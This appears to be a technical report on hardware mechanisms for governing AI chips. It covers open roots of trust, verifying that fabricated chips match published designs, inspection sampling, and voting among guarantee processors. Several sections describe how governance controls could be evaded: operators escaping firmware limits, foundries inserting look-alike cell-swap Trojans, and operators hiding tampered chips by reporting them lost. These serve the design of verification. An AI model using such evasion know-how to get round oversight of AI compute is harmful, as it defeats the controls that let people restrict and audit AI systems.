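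Public disclosure of vulnerabilities is a harder problem for governance firmware than for ordinary software, where owners learn that they should update. Governance firmware restricts the owners, and some will learn from the disclosure how to escape it. The project could tell verifiers first and have licences require the repaired version before it published the details. That works for firmware flaws, provided they are not in the licence check itself. For a flaw in the boot ROM, the verifier would need enough warning to arrange inspections or replace the chips.

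Bryankel argues that if the whole industry uses one design, everyone can concentrate on hardening it instead of each company repeating the same mistakes. But one undiscovered flaw would then affect chips from every manufacturer. This weakens Petrie and Aarne's idea of a two-out-of-three vote among guarantee processors from different makers. If all three contain Caliptra with the same ROM, an attack on that ROM might defeat all three. It would be better for at least one to have an unrelated root of trust. OpenTitan would only partly meet this need because it shares some circuits with Caliptra.

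Even perfect source code describes only the intended design. The foundry or the chipmaker could have built something different, and the published files would not show the difference. The rest of an AI chip also remains closed. Caliptra would be a very small part of the chip, and its information about the rest would be limited to what its measurements cover.

### How far this is from a guarantee processor

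FlexHEG needs a processor that does much more than boot securely. The table compares the two open designs against the main requirements in Petrie and Aarne's proposals.

| A guarantee processor should | Earl Grey | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved firmware and refuse old versions | Yes | Yes |
| Attest to its identity and firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Accept updates only from *k* of *n* parties | No, each stage has one signer | No, it checks two signers |
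| Keep usage records when the power is off | Yes, in flash on the chip | Only if the chipmaker adds storage |
| Examine the AI chip's data and instructions | No | No |
| Wipe its keys after a break-in | Partly, but the enclosure's sensors are missing | Only if the chipmaker adds the response |
| Stop the AI chip when a licence runs out | Not without new firmware and wiring | Not without new firmware and wiring |

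The largest gap is in computing power. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs, while Earl Grey's connections carry tens of megabytes a second at best, making it more than ten thousand times too slow to inspect that traffic. Caliptra's core has similar limits. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 240,000 times the core's working memory. Neither design could check how an operator trained such a model, although either could sign a result that a faster processor calculated.

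A more realistic plan is to build one of these open roots of trust into a larger guarantee processor, where it would hold the keys and check the firmware at start-up. Most of the engineering would then go into the larger processor, which needs fast network links, memory controllers and encryption circuits. Companies normally license these parts under confidentiality agreements, so FlexHEG's designers would have to pay for open versions or persuade the suppliers to let all parties inspect theirs.

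The rule that at least *k* parties must approve an update is easier to add, because several parties can already share one signing key. Each holds a piece of the key, and at least *k* of them must cooperate to produce a signature. The chip would check it like any ordinary signature, so it would need no new ROM. These methods are well established for elliptic-curve signatures but newer for quantum-resistant ones. OpenTitan, however, is moving away from joint approval. Google presents its transfer of ownership as a way to "move away from co-signing" and give owners control over their own updates.

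This arrangement would be less flexible than FlexHEG's list of named signers. The chip could not identify which parties had approved an update, and anyone who had ever assembled *k* pieces could sign alone from then on. The parties would also have to agree on the signers and create the key together before the manufacturer programmed the key's hash into the first chip's fuses.

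## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design

A published design reassures a verifier only if the chip in the operator's data centre matches it. Somebody could make a change at any of the four steps between the source code and that chip. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan.

| Step | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to firmware image | The build machine adds code that is not in the source | Build the firmware again and compare |
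| Circuit description to layout | A design tool or an employee alters the circuits | Prove that the two are logically equivalent |
| Layout to silicon | The foundry, or someone who intercepts the files, changes the layout before production | Photograph finished chips and compare them with the layout |
| Silicon to installed device | Someone swaps the chip after the inspection | Choose chips from the data centre itself, or inspect them in place |

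### Building the firmware again

An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the firmware can add code before the company signs it. In 2020 intruders did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. They swapped in an altered source file during compilation, and up to 18,000 customers installed the signed update. The company's own copy of the source code was unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

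A build is reproducible if everyone who starts with the same source code, compiler and settings gets the same file, bit for bit. A verifier can then compile the published code and compare the hash of the result with the hash in a chip's attestation or in a log of signed firmware. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. For example, the tools may insert the date or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Developers have to remove these differences and publish the exact version of every tool. A verifier cannot recreate the signature without the private key, so it compares only the part of the file that the signature covers.

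*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chip owners could compile FlexHEG's firmware updates themselves. If the operator and the verifier each compile an update and get the published hash, an attacker who tampered with the compilation would have had to corrupt both of their builds as well as the original.

People checking a design might all be using the same corrupt compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. One defence is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the final output differs from the original compiler, the difference needs an explanation.

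### The boot ROM and the fuses

A verifier can also rebuild the boot ROM from source to learn what bits the silicon should contain. Checking what bits it does contain is harder, because attestation starts with code in the ROM, and an altered ROM could report the hash of the published one. OpenTitan has a separate circuit that hashes the ROM at every start and uses the result in calculating the chip's keys. The verifier then has to trust that circuit, so somebody eventually has to inspect the silicon. In many ROMs, each bit is the presence or absence of a tiny connection, which is visible under a microscope. In others, it depends on doping, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour, and most microscopes can't detect those.

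The fuses also need to be checked. Even if every transistor matches the design and the ROM is genuine, the factory could have put a hash of the operator's public key into a spare key slot. The chip would then accept firmware signed by the operator. Photographs of other chips would not reveal this, because the factory programs each chip's fuses separately.

The verifier needs evidence of the non-secret fuse settings from every chip. The stored hash of a key does not show whose key it is. The manufacturer should therefore supply the public keys behind each hash, so that the verifier can recalculate the hash. Because some fuses stay writable, the verifier has to repeat the check during the chip's life.

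### From circuit description to layout

Chip designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made circuits in a library the foundry supplies. An inverter, for example, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Design tools turn the published description into a network of these cells and then into a layout file, which describes every shape the foundry should print.

Existing tools can prove mathematically that the network of cells does what the description specifies. Other tools extract a circuit from the layout and compare it with the network. Companies use both kinds of tools to catch mistakes, and the tools should catch many deliberate changes too. But an outside verifier would need the layout and the foundry's cell library, which companies normally share only under confidentiality agreements. The designer might let experts from a rival state run the tools at its offices,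 but those experts would have good reason to distrust its computers.

The layout needs to be checked before the chip is compared with it. If the designer added a Trojan before finishing the layout, the silicon would match the layout and the comparison would not reveal the Trojan.

### Photographing the silicon

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best public test of the next step, comparing a chip with its layout. It assumes that the layout is trustworthy and that the factory or the transport is not. Thorben Moos had designed four chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that because the team could not add Trojans to finished chips, Moos altered the design files instead. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or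 where they were.

Each chip differed from its altered file at ten random positions. At four of them, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, as if a foundry had added logic in an empty space. At the other six, the chip had a different working cell from the one in the file. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then took several thousand pictures of the cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, aligned them with the layout, cut out each cell and compared it with a reference image of the same cell type.

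| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Taking the pictures | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Running the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

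The 517 false alarms are manageable, since a person who spent a minute on each would finish in about nine hours. The three misses are more worrying, because all of them were on the chip with the smallest features. On that 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped that a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software would solve the problem.

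### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether better ones would be enough. They focused on vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into one clean pattern of dots, then measured how much the patterns of different cell types overlapped.

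Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original study missed, and raised only 91 false alarms at 28 nm. At 65 nm it raised more than 5,000, because it misclassified bright blemishes as vias. The original method did much better on that chip, so an inspector would want to use both.

The original test had replaced cells at random, but a skilled attacker would choose a replacement that looks the same. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. Most paired an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. They found one such pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm.

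The team showed the danger by altering a 28 nm layout of Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells made the core treat every program as fully privileged, which would let ordinary software read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The team did not manufacture the chip. A routine test that tries forbidden operations would probably expose this Trojan. One that stayed dormant until a rare signal arrived would be much harder to find by testing, but would need more altered cells.

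Designers can defend against these swaps by avoiding every type of cell that looks the same as another, which at 28 nm meant nine types. In the team's test, this made the chip 0.013% larger and 0.047% slower. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. A verifier should ask for this rule before production, because nobody can apply it to a finished chip.

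The study covers only attackers who swap one library cell for another. A foundry could instead change a transistor's doping without changing its shape. Some electron-microscope techniques can reveal doping, but applying them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

### The size of an AI chip

Petrie and colleagues use 820 mm² as the area of an AI accelerator, about 850 times the area that the Bochum team photographed at 28 nm. At the same speed, one microscope would need three and a half years to photograph the whole chip, and a hundred microscopes would need 13 days. AI chips also have much smaller features. Halving the width of each pixel to capture them would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the 13 days to 51. Imaging time also depends heavily on the settings used. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times ranging from minutes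 to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip 1.5 mm square.

A state could afford to do this for one chip of an important design, but the result might be poor. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells looked more alike at 28 nm than on the older processes, and they expect the trend to continue. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading-edge AI chip. Some of the newest processes also run power wiring across the back of the silicon, which would block the view from that side.

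Photographing only the root of trust is more realistic than photographing the whole chip. The complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem, for example, is roughly as complex as the 28 nm chip in the study. Inspectors could photograph the root of trust on many chips and scan one or two chips in full. The designer would have to keep the root of trust in one place and say where it is. The full scans would still matter, because a few added wires elsewhere on the chip could connect a debug port to a root of trust that matches its published design.

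Alternatively, designers could put the guarantee processor on a separate chip made with an older process. Inspectors could then check it more reliably, but it would be slower and might not keep up with the AI chip.

### Looking at the chip that is in use

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the verifier has to examine a different chip from the one in use. A type of X-ray imaging can show transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. The chip has to travel there and back, and someone could swap it on the way.

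*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a much cheaper method that works on a chip already soldered to its board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where ordinary camera sensors are still slightly sensitive. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and lit the back of the chip with infrared LEDs. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layers of metal and returns to the camera. A laboratory instrument for similar work costs about a million dollars.

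The pictures are coarse. In one, each pixel covers 1.67 microns, while a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall. An inspector could recognise a substitute chip, an extra block of memory or an added processor, but would miss the two-cell change to Ibex.

Huang proposes combining the pictures with a self-test that checks the small details. A Trojan might fake the correct results, so the test should mix in data from the chip's normal operation. The Trojan would then need extra circuits to keep track of that data, and these might be large enough to see in the pictures. Huang estimates that a few bits of such data would be enough at 28 nm and that smaller processes would need more. The paper does not demonstrate this on a real Trojan.

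The method suits operators particularly well because Huang designed it for owners who trust no third party, least of all the vendor. An operator could use it to look for chips swapped during shipping. On an AI accelerator, technicians would first have to remove the heat sink and any lid. A sealed enclosure would also block the camera, so both sides would want pictures taken before it was sealed.

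### How many chips to inspect

The arithmetic for random checks of enclosures applies to chips as well. If somebody has altered a fraction *f* of them, *n* random inspections find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*f* when *f* is small. The table applies this to 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. That number of chips is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues say frontier developers' clusters have more than 100,000 H100s.

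| Altered chips | Fraction | Inspections for a 95% chance | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | $9 million |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many inspections, and if the attacker has used cells that look identical to the originals, no number of inspections will be enough.

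Imaging time also limits how many chips can be checked. At 40 hours per chip, ten microscopes would need 50 days to photograph the root of trust on 300 chips. Photographing 300 whole AI chips would take about a thousand microscope-years.

A foundry cannot easily alter only a few large chips, because it prints every copy of a design from the same set of masks, and a second set for a leading-edge process costs millions of dollars. If the attacker changes the only set, every chip has the Trojan and a single good inspection can find it. An attacker could more easily alter only some of the small chips, because one mask holds many copies. If a guarantee processor measured 5 mm by 5 mm, about 30 copies would fit on a mask. Altering just one of them would make *f* about 3%, and inspectors would need to examine around 90 chips.

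The verifier has to choose which chips to inspect, preferably from the operator's racks and without warning. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator might tamper with a few devices and report them as lost. If the operator can report losses after seeing the inspectors' list, it can keep the altered chips out of the sample, and the sampling calculation no longer holds. An agreement should therefore count a missing chip as a failed inspection unless the operator can prove what happened to it.

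Destroying 300 chips out of 100,000 costs 0.3% of the total value, and a treaty could provide for reimbursement. The operator would want to erase its data and keys first, and the chip's designer would have to accept that inspectors may learn trade secrets. Destruction makes less sense for a facility with only a few dozen chips, where inspectors would have to rely more on infrared pictures and tests.

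The smallest *f* the verifier should worry about depends on the attacker's goal, as with physical attacks. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, 100 unrestricted chips matter little because they are only 0.1% of the cluster. But a single altered chip may be enough to steal a model's weights or a shared secret, and random inspection will almost certainly miss it.

### Reprogrammable chips and rival makers

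Another approach is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. The foundry does not know what circuit the chip will become, so it cannot easily design a Trojan that targets the usage limit. Petrie and Aarne add that the parties can audit the configuration publicly, that the chip's regular structure may be easier to inspect, and that different chips can use different arrangements of the same logic.

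The configuration file then needs the same protection as firmware, because an operator who can replace it can replace the whole processor. In 2020 researchers in Bochum disclosed Starbleed, a flaw in a widely used family of FPGAs from the American company Xilinx. It let attackers decrypt and alter configuration files, and Xilinx could not repair chips already sold. The circuit that loads the file is also fixed, so a foundry knows where it is.

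FlexHEG's two-out-of-three vote among guarantee processors from rival makers would also guard against a Trojan in any one of them. Engineers use similar arrangements in safety-critical machines to survive random faults. If each maker has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

compared with 10% for a single processor. Two corrupt makers would also have to cooperate, or at least produce the same false result.

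But the chance that at least one of the three processors is corrupt rises to 27%. One corrupt processor cannot win the vote, but it might sabotage the chip, as Petrie and Aarne warn, or leak secrets through its power consumption. The parties also have to trust the circuit that counts the votes, though it can be small enough to inspect thoroughly. Petrie and colleagues ask whether there is any good reason not to combine the two ideas by using three FPGAs that vote.

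If restricted work needed approval from two processors, one chosen by each side, neither side could use its own processor to cheat, but either could stop the work. A verifier might accept this arrangement more readily than an operator would.

### How arms inspectors approached the problem

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem since the late 1980s. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that past treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly covered missiles and bombers, partly because inspecting warheads risked revealing how they worked.

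An information barrier measures a warhead's radiation, compares the result with what a genuine warhead should give, and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged it to pass a fake. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that no system had met both requirements after thirty years of research, mainly because neither side could trust the electronics.

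Most earlier designs were meant to be simple but ended up with complicated parts. Some ran on Intel 486 processors, and one used Windows XP. A joint project by Britain and Norway published its software and circuit diagrams, but anyone using the device still had to trust the modern chips inside it.

Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II home computers, for a warhead detector. Enthusiasts have mapped all 4,237 of its transistors from photographs and built a working replica from separate components. The chip's designers are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor for this use, because nobody had yet imagined it.

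The prototype is an Apple IIe with two added circuit boards and a standard radiation detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, *M*ᵢ, with the count *T*ᵢ from a reference object:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. In 150 measurements of each, the totals did not overlap. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes, small enough for both sides to read every instruction.

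Even old chips need inspection. Factories still make the 6502, so somebody could produce a modern copy with a Trojan. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking the age of the parts or examining them with X-rays. The prototype also contains newer components, such as the converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and the parties would have to examine those too.

Governance hardware has to work under harder conditions than a warhead measurement, which takes minutes and lets both sides watch the device throughout. An AI chip spends years in the operator's building. The computing task is also far larger. Even if a 6502 could process one byte in every cycle of its 1 MHz clock, it would take 39 hours just to read the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters. A chip that simple could not monitor a training run, but it might be able to count the votes of three faster processors and control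 the switch that lets the AI chip run.
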